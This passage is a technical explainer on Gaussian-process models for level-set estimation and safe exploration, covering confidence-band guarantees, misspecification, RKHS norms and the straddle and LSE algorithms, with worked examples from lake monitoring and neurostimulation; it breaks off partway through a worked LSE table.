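# Learning level sets and safe regions with Gaussian processes, and what happens to the guarantees when the model is wrong

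## What is being learned, and what is a Gaussian process?

Level-set estimation is the problem of finding the inputs at which an unknown function lies above a chosen threshold, using a small number of costly and noisy measurements. Safe exploration adds the restriction that every measurement must be taken at an input where the function is above the threshold, because a value below it does harm. Most algorithms for both problems model the function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction for every input and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithms come with guarantees, for instance that with 95% probability no measurement will be unsafe. These guarantees are proved for functions that fit the model, and the function being measured in a real lake or a real patient may not fit it.

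The toxic cyanobacterium *Planktothrix rubescens* forms a horizontal layer in Lake Zurich in summer and autumn, somewhere between 5 and 18 metres down. *Fully Autonomous Focused Exploration for Robotic Environmental Monitoring* (Hitz, Gotovos and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot boat that looks for water where the concentration exceeds a given value. The boat travels along a fixed line at constant speed while a winch raises and lowers a probe, which measures the fluorescence of the organism's main pigment. As readings arrive, the software updates its map and steers the probe towards water that it cannot yet classify as above or below that value. A reading in the wrong place wastes some time and battery charge.

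Mistakes are more dangerous in electrical stimulation of the nervous system. A clinician has to choose electrodes, current and frequency, and often the only way to learn what a setting does to a patient is to try it. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, warn that slightly too much current in the wrong location can start a seizure, and that the tolerable range differs between patients. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, nevertheless used an algorithm to select electrode patterns for a tetraplegic patient. Testing a bad setting injures the patient, or at least causes brief pain, before the algorithm can learn from the measurement.

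### Thresholds, sets and noisy measurements

Here x is an input (a position in the lake, a stimulation setting), f(x) is the unknown value there, and h is the threshold. The superlevel set, or level set, contains every x with f(x) ≥ h. The remaining inputs make up the sublevel set. When values below h are harmful, "safe" means f(x) ≥ h, and the superlevel set is the safe region. A quantity that is dangerous when large, such as pain, fits this convention after a change of sign. In the lake example, the superlevel set is the water of interest, but it is not a safe region.

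A measurement at x returns y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise, usually assumed to be normal with mean zero and the same variance everywhere. The noise is modest in a lake, but in patients it can be much larger than the effect being measured. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge cite a brain-stimulation experiment in which the effect on reaction time was only 0.185 of a standard deviation. If single measurements vary by one standard deviation, it takes about thirty repetitions to bring the standard error of their average down to the size of that effect. The standard set-up also assumes that f stays fixed during the measurements. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that, for the tetraplegic patient, this meant assuming that the patient's condition and responses did not improve over the course of the therapy.

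Measuring everywhere is rarely practical. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) used recorded chlorophyll data from Lake Zurich and a grid of 10,000 points over one vertical section of the lake, too many for a boat to visit. Their algorithm uses all the earlier readings to choose the next point to measure, an approach called active learning. The aim is to classify every point as above or below a threshold of 1.3 relative fluorescence units while measuring only a small fraction of them.

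### Three tasks that use the same model

Bayesian optimisation looks for the input at which f is largest. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe it as a loop with two components. A surrogate model, commonly a Gaussian process, summarises what the experiments so far imply about f. An acquisition function scores every candidate for the next experiment, favouring high predicted values and high uncertainty. One runs the highest-scoring experiment, updates the model and repeats. Regions where f is clearly low drop out of the search early, and finding the maximum does not require knowing exactly how low f is there.

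Level-set estimation aims to map where f is above or below the threshold h, rather than to find the single best input. Once the measurements establish that the peak is above h, its exact height doesn't matter. The useful measurements are close to the boundary where f crosses h, on both sides of it, at points the model cannot yet classify.

The third task permits measurements only where f(x) ≥ h. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for cases such as therapy and robot control. They pointed out that the existing methods for the other two tasks do not meet this requirement, because optimisers accept low values in order to explore and level-set methods routinely sample below the threshold. A safe algorithm must approach the boundary from the inside. Because f is unknown, the user must supply a seed set of inputs known to be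 safe. The algorithm then extends the certified region step by step, inferring that inputs close to safe ones are probably safe too. The goal is usually still to find a high value of f, but only among the inputs that the algorithm can reach in this way.

The consequences of model errors therefore depend on the task. An optimiser with a bad model may return a mediocre answer, and a level-set algorithm may draw the boundary in the wrong place, which a later survey can correct. In safe exploration, the algorithm uses the model to choose which experiments to run, so the model's errors affect the patient directly.

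### Gaussian processes and kernels

Without some assumption about f, we can't use readings at two depths to infer anything about the water between them, because f could take any value there. A Gaussian process (GP) provides that assumption. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. Here the random variables are the values of f, one for each input. Two functions fully determine the distribution. The mean function m(x) gives the expected value at x before any data, and is often set to zero for convenience. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), which describes how strongly a high value at one input goes together with a high value at the other.

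The kernel carries nearly all of the assumptions. The common ones depend only on the distance r between the two inputs and fall towards zero as r grows, so that neighbours resemble each other and distant inputs are almost independent. Each has a length scale ℓ, which sets what counts as near, and a signal variance s², which sets how far f typically strays from its mean. The squared exponential kernel is

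k(r) = s² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²).

The Matérn family has a further parameter ν that controls smoothness. For ν = 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2 the formulas are short, and as ν goes to infinity the Matérn kernel turns into the squared exponential. With s² = 1, the four kernels give these correlations:

| Kernel | k(r) for s² = 1 | How often f is differentiable | r = ℓ/2 | r = ℓ | r = 2ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn 1/2 | exp(−r/ℓ) | not at all | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
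| Matérn 3/2 | (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) | once | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Matérn 5/2 | (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ) | twice | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Squared exponential | exp(−r²/2ℓ²) | infinitely often | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Differentiability here is in the mean-square sense, as is usual for random functions. The kernels have nearly the same value at a distance of two length scales but differ at short distances, and the shape of k near r = 0 determines how smooth the functions are. A draw from the Matérn 1/2 process is continuous but jagged, like the path of a particle in Brownian motion, while a draw from the squared exponential process is a smooth curve.

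The length scale ℓ stretches or compresses the function along the input axis without changing its smoothness. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, the function rises through its mean once every 2πℓ units on average, so a length scale of 1 metre gives one upward crossing about every 6.3 metres.

Choosing a kernel for a real quantity is partly a matter of judgement. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Covariance Functions*, another chapter of the same book, report that the statistician Michael Stein considers the squared exponential unrealistically smooth for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family instead. They add that, with a finite set of noisy data, it is probably very hard to tell Matérn kernels with ν of 7/2 or more from one another or from the squared exponential. Practitioners have not settled on one kernel either, and Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues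 (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, recommend either the squared exponential or a Matérn kernel as a starting point. The choice of a Gaussian process is much less contested, as all but one of the 110 studies on real hardware that they reviewed used one.

The length scale, the signal variance and the noise variance are the hyperparameters of the model. On Lake Zurich the boat's model had five: a constant mean, a signal variance, a noise level, and separate horizontal and vertical length scales, because the bacteria vary much faster with depth than along the surface. Hitz and colleagues chose the values by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded data most probable. Those data were collected in the summer of 2011, so the model's accuracy depended on the lake still varying in much the same way.

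An example in *Regression* shows the effect of a poor length scale. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted models with ℓ held at wrong values. With ℓ = 0.3, the best-fitting noise level dropped to 0.00005, so the model attributed almost every wobble in the data to the function itself, and its uncertainty grew rapidly away from the data points. With ℓ = 3, the noise level rose to 0.89, and the model fitted the same data as a slowly varying curve with a lot of noise. The true values clearly had a higher likelihood in this example, but Stenger and colleagues caution that maximum likelihood estimates can be poor with only a handful of measurements, as is normal early in an expensive experiment.

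### Predicting from data, by hand

Suppose the algorithm has measured at inputs x₁, …, xₜ and obtained the values y₁, …, yₜ. Conditioning the joint normal distribution on these values gives another Gaussian process, the posterior. With a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance at any input x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y is the list of measured values, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured input, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the part the measurements account for.

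With one measurement the matrices shrink to single numbers. Take the squared exponential kernel with s² = 1 and ℓ = 1, noise variance 0.25, and a single reading y₁ = 2 at x₁ = 0. What does the model predict at x = 1? The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−1/2) = 0.607, and K + σₙ² is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. So

μ(1) = 0.607 × 2 / 1.25 = 0.97

σ²(1) = 1 − 0.607² / 1.25 = 0.71, which gives σ(1) = 0.84.

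At x = 0, the same formulas give a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The mean is below the reading of 2 because the model treats part of the reading as noise. At x = 3, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the measurement has almost no effect on the prediction there.

With the threshold at h = 0.5, this model gives a 71% probability that f(1) ≥ 0.5. With the same reading and every other setting unchanged, the probability falls to 39% if the length scale ℓ is 0.5 and rises to 93% if it is 2. Whether x = 1 looks safe therefore depends largely on the choice of length scale. The reading cannot help make that choice, because the likelihood of a single reading depends on s² + σₙ² and not on ℓ.

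The measured values y do not appear in the formula for σ², so once the hyperparameters are fixed, σ depends on where one measured and not on what one saw. Gotovos and colleagues use this to select 30 measuring points at a time, before any of the 30 results is in. But it also means that surprising data do not change the stated uncertainty. If the reading at x = 0 had been 20 instead of 2, it would have been about 18 standard deviations from the model's prediction, a clear sign of a problem. The mean at x = 1 would have moved to 9.7, but σ(1) would still have been 0.84. The surprise can affect σ only through a fresh estimate of the hyperparameters or a separate check on the model. The algorithms for all three tasks commonly act on a confidence band, the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for some multiplier β. If β is also set without regard to the readings, the width of the band does not depend on them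 either.

### Ways the model can be wrong

Misspecification is any failure of the true function or the noise to meet the model's assumptions. Four kinds matter most for level sets and safe regions:

- The norm is too large: f is rougher or larger, by the kernel's own standard of measurement, than the limit that the guarantee presupposes.
- The kernel or its length scale is wrong: f varies faster, or less smoothly, than the model allows, or varies differently in different places.
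- The function is discontinuous: f jumps at some input, while the model expects neighbouring values to be close.
- The noise is wrong: its variance is larger than stated or changes with the input, its extremes are more frequent than a normal distribution permits, or successive errors depend on one another.

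## What does a confidence band promise, and on what assumptions?

The algorithm uses the band μ(x) ± βσ(x) to classify an input as above the threshold h once the lower edge μ(x) − βσ(x) reaches h, and as below it once the upper edge falls under h. These classifications are correct as long as f stays inside the band. Guarantees for level-set estimation and safe exploration therefore rest on the band containing f at all inputs and all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. A separate 95% interval at each input would be too weak. The algorithm examines hundreds of inputs in every round and acts on those whose lower edge happens to be high, so it would soon act on an input where the interval doesn't contain f.

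The probability in that statement has two possible meanings. In the Bayesian reading, f is drawn at random from the Gaussian-process prior, with a new draw for each run of the algorithm. If δ = 0.05, the band contains f in at least 95% of such runs. Because this is an average over functions, the band may fail nearly every time for some functions, provided that those functions are rare under the prior.

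In the frequentist reading, f is one fixed function and only the measurement noise is random. The 95% then holds separately for each function whose norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most B. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, take this view and call the Gaussian process "only an aid to algorithm design". They still compute μ and σ from the usual formulas, but without assuming that f came from the prior.

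A clinician would probably prefer the frequentist guarantee because it applies to the patient being treated, not to an average over hypothetical patients. But it holds only if the norm of the patient's response function is at most B, and B is hard to know in practice.

### The Bayesian band

Suppose that the set D of possible inputs is finite, with |D| members. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, obtain a band for this case from the tail of the normal distribution. Before round t the algorithm has t − 1 readings. Given those readings, f(x) is normal with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so at any one input

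Pr( |f(x) − μ(x)| > βσ(x) ) ≤ exp(−β²/2).

The posterior is still the correct distribution of f however the algorithm chose its earlier inputs, because the readings determine those choices.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The chance that f leaves the band somewhere in D in round t is therefore at most |D| exp(−β²/2). To cover every round, one gives round t a share 6δ/(π²t²) of the total failure probability. These shares add up to δ, because the sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6. Setting |D| exp(−β²/2) equal to the share and solving for β gives

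β = √( 2 log( |D|π²t² / (6δ) ) ).

With 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.0 in the first round and 5.0 in the tenth, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval at one input. β grows slowly with the number of inputs because it depends on their logarithm, so 10,000 inputs would raise the first-round value only from 4.0 to 5.0. If the experiment is known to stop after ten rounds, the user can split δ equally among them and use β = 4.45 throughout. The union bound still makes the band wider than necessary, because it counts neighbouring inputs as separate chances of failure even though their values are correlated.

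The earlier worked example had a reading of 2 at x = 0, a noise variance of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.5. If that input is one of 100, the band's lower edge at x = 0 after one reading is 1.6 − 4.36 × 0.45 = −0.35. This is below the threshold, so even the input just measured can't be certified as safe. Three readings with an average of 2 raise the lower edge to 0.55, and x = 0 counts as safe.

Depth and electrical current are continuous, so D is usually infinite and the sum over inputs diverges. The standard remedy is a grid. Suppose that every input x lies within a distance τ of some grid point g. Then

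|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(g)| + |f(g) − μ(g)| + |μ(g) − μ(x)|.

The union bound over the grid controls the middle term. The outer terms are at most τ times the steepest slopes of f and μ, respectively. After a similar allowance for the difference between σ(g) and σ(x), the band's half-width is βσ(x) plus a small constant. On an interval of length 10, a grid with τ = 0.01 needs about 500 points and gives β = 4.3 at a single fixed time. Reducing τ to 0.001 shrinks the constant roughly tenfold and raises β only to 4.8.

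The argument needs a limit on the slope of f, and in the Bayesian reading that slope is random. Srinivas and colleagues assume that very steep draws are very improbable under the prior, and set aside part of δ for them. The assumption holds for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 2, but not for the jagged draws of Matérn 1/2. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) likewise derive a probable limit on the slope from the prior, for use in controlling robots and other physical systems. They take a Bayesian approach because the constants in the frequentist bounds are very difficult to calculate. The Bayesian multiplier contains no unknown property of f, so anyone with a kernel can compute it, but whether it means anything for a real function depends entirely on the prior.

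### The RKHS and its norm

The frequentist route starts from a space of functions that the kernel generates. Choose some centres c₁, …, cₙ and weights α₁, …, αₙ, and form

f(x) = α₁k(x, c₁) + … + αₙk(x, cₙ).

The squared norm ‖f‖² of this function is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs i, j. The RKHS consists of all functions of this form, with any finite number of centres, and their limits in this norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that when the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean μ has this form, with its centres at the measured inputs.

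For the squared exponential kernel with s² = 1, ℓ = 1 and centres at 0 and 1, the function with both weights equal to 1 has squared norm 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.607 = 3.21, so its norm is 1.79. The function with weights 1 and −1 has norm 0.89. Its norm is smaller only because its values stay between −0.56 and 0.56, while the first function reaches 1.76. Divided by the function's largest absolute value, the norm is 1.02 for the first function, which has a single broad hump, and 1.59 for the second, which changes sign within one length scale.

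Narrow features can have a much larger norm than this. Consider a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and width w, exp(−x²/2w²), when the kernel's length scale is 1. Its squared norm, computed as an integral over frequencies, is w²/√(2w² − 1). The norm is 1 for w = 1, 1.26 for w = 0.75 and 2.4 for w = 0.71, and it is infinite for w = 0.707 and below. A perfectly smooth bump 30% narrower than the kernel is therefore outside the RKHS, and no B is large enough to include it.

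The inner product ⟨f, g⟩ that belongs to this norm has the reproducing property f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, where k(·, x) is the kernel centred at x. Because each value of f is an inner product, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |⟨f, g⟩| ≤ ‖f‖‖g‖, turns a bound on the norm into bounds on the values. With s² = 1 it gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ everywhere, so a function that reaches 2 has a norm of at least 2. Chowdhury and Gopalan apply the same inequality to the difference between two values of f. For the squared exponential kernel this gives |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·|x − x′|/ℓ, so a function with norm at most B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ.

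### From the norm to a band

Without noise, the band follows in a few lines. Write the posterior mean as μ(x) = w₁f(x₁) + … + wₜf(xₜ), with weights w = K⁻¹k(x). By the reproducing property,

f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨ f, k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ) ⟩,

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of the right-hand function in the brackets. The square of that norm is

k(x, x) − 2wᵀk(x) + wᵀKw = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x) = σ²(x).

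Hence |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖σ(x) at every input and for every set of measurements, with no probability involved. The posterior standard deviation σ(x), introduced as a measure of belief, is here the largest possible error at x for a function of norm 1.

Noise adds a second term. Write λ for the noise variance that the model uses, which need not be the true one. The weights become w = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), and the error becomes

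f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨ f, k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ) ⟩ − Σ wᵢεᵢ.

By the same algebra, the first term is at most B√(σ²(x) − λΣwᵢ²), which is no larger than Bσ(x). The quantity under the root cannot be negative, so Σwᵢ² is at most σ²(x)/λ.

The second term requires an assumption about the noise, usually that it is sub-Gaussian with constant R. This means roughly that its extremes are no more frequent than those of a normal variable with standard deviation R. If the experimenter fixed all the inputs in advance, the weights would be fixed numbers and the sum Σwᵢεᵢ would be sub-Gaussian with a constant of at most Rσ(x)/√λ. The multiplier at one input would then be B + (R/√λ)√(2 log(2/δ)), or 4.7 for B = 2, R² = λ and δ = 0.05. As before, a grid would extend the bound to all inputs with a logarithmic increase in the multiplier.

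An adaptive algorithm chooses each input after seeing the earlier readings, so the weights depend on the noise. For example, if it measures an input again only when the first reading there was high, averaging reduces the positive errors but leaves the negative ones uncorrected, and its estimates are too low on average. The Bayesian derivation avoided this problem by conditioning on the readings, which is possible only if f has a probability distribution.

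The frequentist solution is a self-normalised inequality, which limits the accumulated noise in every direction of the function space at once, relative to how much the algorithm has measured in that direction. A second use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all x and t together,

|Σ wᵢεᵢ| ≤ (R/√λ) √( log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ) ) σ(x).

The inequality already holds for all inputs, so no grid is necessary. The drawback is the determinant term, which grows with the number and variety of the measurements.

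### Information gain and four multipliers

Half of that logarithm, ½ log det(I + K/λ), is the information gain, an information-theoretic measure of how much noisy readings at the chosen inputs reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. Srinivas and colleagues show that it is the sum of ½ log(1 + σ²/λ) over the readings, where σ² is the posterior variance at each reading's input just before that reading. With s² = 1 and λ = 0.25, a first reading at x = 0 contributes 0.80. A second reading adds 0.29 if it is at the same place, 0.67 if it is at x = 1, and 0.80 if it is far away.

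The maximum information gain γ is the largest total information about f that any t inputs could yield. It depends on the kernel, the domain and λ, but not on f. In d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues found that γ grows no faster than (log t)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, and at most like a power of t for Matérn kernels. Later work lowered the exponent to d/(2ν + d), which is one half for a Matérn 3/2 kernel in three dimensions. Computing γ exactly is intractable in general, but always measuring at whichever input is currently most uncertain yields at least 63% of it. Dividing the information gained this way by 0.63 therefore gives an upper bound on γ.

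Four frequentist multipliers recur in the literature on safe exploration. Below, B bounds the norm itself, and each multiplier's value is for B = 2, R = 1, λ = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| Source of the bound | Multiplier β | Noise | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | √(2B² + 300γ log³(t/δ)) | bounded | 472 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))) | sub-Gaussian | 6.2 |
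| Fiedler and co-workers (2021) | B + (R/√λ)√(log det(I + K/λ) + t log max(1, λ) + 2 log(1/δ)) | sub-Gaussian | at most 6.0 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori (2013) | B + (R/√λ)√(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)) | sub-Gaussian | at most 6.0 |

The first formula was a theoretical breakthrough because it covered adaptive measurements of any function in the RKHS, but its multiplier is so large that it is nearly useless in a program. In the earlier example, where readings at x = 0 average 2 and the threshold is 0.5, a multiplier of 472 would require almost 25,000 readings to certify x = 0, even if the multiplier grew no further. With Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier, B = 2 and R = 0.5, four readings are enough. Sui and colleagues still used the first formula in their 2015 safety theorem, but implementations have generally replaced it with a small constant such as 2, which the theorem does not cover.

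Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm, and they allow unbounded noise. Their formula still contains γ, the worst case over all possible measurements. The last two formulas instead use the determinant for the inputs the algorithm actually measured, which can be computed directly and is often much smaller. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, write such a multiplier with a running sum over the readings, so each new measurement adds one term. The 2021 formula differs from Abbasi-Yadkori's only when λ exceeds 1.

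Abbasi-Yadkori's bound appeared in a doctoral thesis and is at least as tight as the other three, but researchers overlooked it for years. In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu (2023) derived an almost equivalent inequality more simply. They remarked that central papers on the problem had not referred to Abbasi-Yadkori's bound and that others had independently rediscovered weaker versions. Fiedler and colleagues, who compared the formulas in 2024, believe that the bound's explicit form had not appeared in print before.

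### How narrow can a valid band be?

Abbasi-Yadkori's band still multiplies the noise constant by σ(x), which is large wherever there are no data. This makes the band wider than necessary there, because noise in distant readings has almost no effect on μ(x). Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, bound the two sources of error separately, using B√(σ²(x) − λΣwᵢ²) for the unknown function and a multiple of √(Σwᵢ²) for the noise. They use a grid to extend the bound to all inputs. In simulations with up to 1,000 randomly placed inputs in one, two and three dimensions, their band enclosed a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting, and the advantage grew with the dimension.

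They also consider noise with heavier tails. With 500 grid points, one fixed time and δ = 0.05, their noise multiplier is 4.6 for sub-Gaussian noise but 141 if one knows only the variance. The band is therefore narrow partly because it assumes that extreme errors are rare.

Their proofs assume that the inputs are fixed in advance, though, whereas an algorithm that searches for a boundary chooses them adaptively. Other recent work allows adaptive inputs. Flynn and Reeb, in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024), derive narrower bands for this setting. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends the self-normalised inequality to other kinds of noise, and *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) gives a version that uses the noise's variance as well as a bound on its size.

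A logarithmic term is enough when the inputs are fixed in advance, so Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi posed an open problem in 2021: whether a better proof could remove the information gain from the adaptive multiplier altogether. Lattimore showed in 2023 that the extra width is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) settled the original version for the worst case over kernels, showing that a multiplier of order B + (R/√λ)√γ is necessary in general.

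The proof constructs a case in which the band has to be that wide. The input has two coordinates, a and b, and the kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic one in b. The true function is linear, f(a, b) = −Ba. The values of b follow a fixed schedule, mostly repeated passes over equally spaced points. The rule for choosing a uses the noise in earlier readings, which correlates a with the model's errors, so the regression fits part of the noise as a slope in a. With enough readings, the error at one input fixed in advance exceeds a constant times (B + (R/√λ)√γ)σ with probability at least 6/11.

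The result rules out a general theorem with a logarithmic multiplier for every kernel and every way of choosing inputs, so the narrower bands of Teutsch and colleagues cannot simply carry over to adaptive measurement. A band for one particular algorithm might still be narrower, since no real survey would choose its measurements to make its own estimates misleading. It is also unknown whether the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, without the added linear part, permit such a counterexample.

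### The two readings assume different functions

The two kinds of band differ both in whether they average over functions and in which functions they cover. When the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels on an interval, functions drawn from the Gaussian process prior almost never satisfy the frequentist assumption.

The reason is visible in a series expansion. Hu and Simchi-Levi write each function in the RKHS as

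f(x) = w₁√λ₁ φ₁(x) + w₂√λ₂ φ₂(x) + …,

where the φₘ are fixed functions that oscillate faster and faster, and the λₘ are positive numbers, determined by the kernel, that shrink towards zero. (The weights wₘ and numbers λₘ here are unrelated to the w and λ of the regression formulas.) The squared norm of f is w₁² + w₂² + …, and f belongs to the RKHS only if this sum is finite. A draw from the Gaussian process has the same expansion, with independent standard normal weights. Each wₘ² is then 1 on average, so the first M terms of the sum add up to about M, and the total is infinite with probability one. The series for f(x) itself still converges, because the shrinking factors √λₘ damp the later terms.

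Driscoll proved more generally in 1973 that, under mild conditions, the draws of a Gaussian process lie in a given RKHS with probability either zero or one. For Matérn kernels, the gap can be measured in derivatives. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (Oliveira, 2026) uses the known fact that the RKHS of a Matérn kernel in d dimensions consists of functions with ν + d/2 square-integrable derivatives, where fractional orders have a precise meaning. The draws have only just under ν, as Kanagawa and colleagues explain in a 2018 review. For Matérn 3/2 in two dimensions, the frequentist guarantee requires a function with 2.5 derivatives, but draws from the prior have fewer than 1.5. The posterior mean is smoother than the draws and always lies in the RKHS, even though, in the Bayesian reading, the function it estimates does not.

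On a finite set of inputs, every function has a finite norm if the kernel matrix is invertible. Sui and colleagues work with finite sets and note that their norm assumption then holds automatically for suitable kernels. They also model the function as a draw from the Gaussian process, which is legitimate in that setting. But the norm can still be large. The squared norm of a draw on |D| inputs follows a chi-squared distribution with |D| degrees of freedom, whatever the length scale. With 100 inputs, a typical draw has a norm of about 10, and 5% of draws exceed 11.1. With 10,000 inputs, the typical norm is 100. Someone who sets the norm bound B to 2 and then tests the band on simulated draws is therefore testing it almost entirely on functions the guarantee doesn't cover. The band may well contain those functions anyway, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

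Conversely, the Bayesian guarantee can fail for a particular function of small norm, because the prior gives any single function probability zero. Srinivas and colleagues therefore state that neither of their two theorems includes the other.

A smoother kernel has a smaller information gain and hence a narrower frequentist band, but Lederer and colleagues caution that it also has a smaller RKHS, so the band is valid for fewer functions. Bogunovic and Krause observe that, for the broad class of kernels called universal, any continuous function, even one outside the RKHS, is within any chosen distance ε of some function in the RKHS at every input. For a draw from the prior, cutting off the series after M terms gives such an approximation, with a norm of about √M. The closer the approximation has to be, the larger B must be for the guarantee to hold.

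## How do algorithms find a level set with few measurements?

A confidence band lets an algorithm classify some inputs immediately, but the algorithm still has to decide where to measure next. It could measure where σ is largest, but this spreads the measurements evenly and wastes many of them where f is clearly far from the threshold h. It could instead measure where it is least certain which side of h the function lies on. This rule tends to stay near the first boundary point it finds, because when the estimate μ(x) is very close to h, the class of x remains in doubt however small σ(x) becomes.

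### The straddle rule

Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, combined the two considerations in one score,

straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|,

and measured at the candidate where it was highest. A negative score means that h lies outside the ordinary 95% interval at x. In the earlier worked example, with one reading of 2 at x = 0 and h = 0.5, the scores at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −0.22, 1.18, 1.66 and 1.48. Of these four points the rule picks x = 2, where the estimate of 0.22 is fairly close to the threshold and the reading at 0 has hardly reduced σ.

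Bryan and colleagues tested several rules on artificial functions. They counted the measurements each rule needed before the model put 99% of test points on the correct side of the threshold (95% for the function with four inputs).

| Rule for the next measurement | Sinusoid, 2 inputs | Discontinuous function, 2 inputs | Sinusoid, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Most doubtful class (entropy) | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
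| Largest variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Entropy × variance | 117 | 1,621 | 1,210 |
| Probability of misclassification × σ | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Straddle did not always perform best. Most of the gain comes from combining uncertainty about whether a point is above or below the threshold with uncertainty about the function's value there, and the exact formula matters less.

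Bryan and colleagues applied their rule for choosing simulations to a real problem in cosmology. They wanted to find all combinations of seven parameters of the universe that fit the observed microwave background at the 95% level. Each simulation took about three minutes, and choosing the next one from 2,000 random candidates took 20 seconds. The rule worked well, but it has no stopping criterion, and they proved nothing about the accuracy of the resulting map.

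### The LSE algorithm, step by step

The LSE algorithm in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* adds both. It works on a finite set D of inputs, sorts them into three sets (above, below and undecided), and needs an accuracy parameter ε > 0 from the user. At the start every input is undecided. Each round has three steps:

1. For every undecided x, compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) and intersect it with the interval kept from earlier rounds. Call the result [l, u]. It can shrink but never grow.
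2. Label x "above" if l + ε > h, and "below" if u − ε ≤ h. Labels are permanent.
3. Measure at the undecided x with the largest ambiguity, min(u − h, h − l).

The algorithm stops when no undecided inputs remain. The ambiguity is the distance from the threshold h to the nearer end of the interval, so it is large only if the interval extends well beyond h on both sides. Without the intersections, u and l would be μ + βσ and μ − βσ, and the ambiguity would equal βσ − |μ − h|, which is the straddle score when β = 1.96.

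This example has five inputs, x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and uses the squared exponential kernel with s² = 1 and ℓ = 1. The noise variance is 0.01, h = 0, ε = 0.2 and, to keep the numbers simple, β = 2. Before any measurements, every interval is [−2, 2] and all ambiguities are equal, so the choice of first input is arbitrary, and we start at x = 0. The table gives the intervals after each measurement, with the ambiguity in brackets for undecided inputs.

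| Latest reading | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 at x = 0 | [1.29, 1.68], above | [−0.69, 2] (0.69) | [−1.78, 2] (1.78) | [−1.98, 2] (1.98) | [−2.00, 2] (2.00) |
| −1.2 at x = 4 | above | [−0.69, 2] (0.69) | [−1.78, 2] (1.78) | [−1.98, 0.89] (0.89) | [−1.39, −0.99], below |
| 0.1 at x = 2 | above | [−0.27, 2] (0.27) | [−0.10, 0.30], above | [−1.86, 0.52] (0.52) | below |
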